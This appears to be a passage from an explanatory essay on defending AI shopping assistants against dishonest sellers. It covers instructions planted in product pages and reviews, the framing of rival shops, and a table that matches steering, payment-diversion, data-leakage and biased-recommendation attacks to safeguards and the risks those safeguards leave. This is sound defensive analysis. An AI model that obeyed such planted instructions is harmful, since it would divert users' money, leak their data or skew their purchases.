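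A thief with a disposable shop loses almost nothing from a ban, so marketplaces could require a deposit from new sellers or hold back their income until the time for complaints has passed. If marketplaces banned every shop whose pages contained planted instructions, a dishonest seller could get a rival banned by posting such instructions in a review on the rival's page. Marketplaces therefore need evidence of who wrote the text before they penalize a shop, which is easier to get for a product description than for a review.

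These measures don't protect users against the assistant's own provider, which controls the model, the filters, the approval screen and the records of what the assistant rejected. Protection against the provider requires outside audits like those described earlier. In the meantime, users can ask for a comparison table that includes the cheaper options.

### Matching the safeguards to the attacks

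| Attack | Safeguards that help most | What they cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Restricted data types for reviews and descriptions; price checks; audits backed by penalties | Lost detail, fact-checking, occasional accusations against honest sellers | False facts, fake reviews and small overpayments on products that are hard to compare |
| Payment diversion | Caps over a set period, approved payees, delays for new ones, and an itemised approval screen that ordinary software controls | Slower purchases and less access to unfamiliar shops | Thefts below the cap, fraud through approved shops and approval by habit |
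| Leakage | No access to accounts the task doesn't need; fixed plans; a check of every outgoing message and form | Less personal help, more interruptions and some failed tasks | Data the task does need, required form fields and routes nobody thought to watch |
| Biased recommendations | Comparison tables, several independent sources, sponsor labels added by ordinary software, and outside audits | Longer answers, and access that providers may not want to give | Omitted options, claims no reliable source has denied and bias in the provider's secret instructions |
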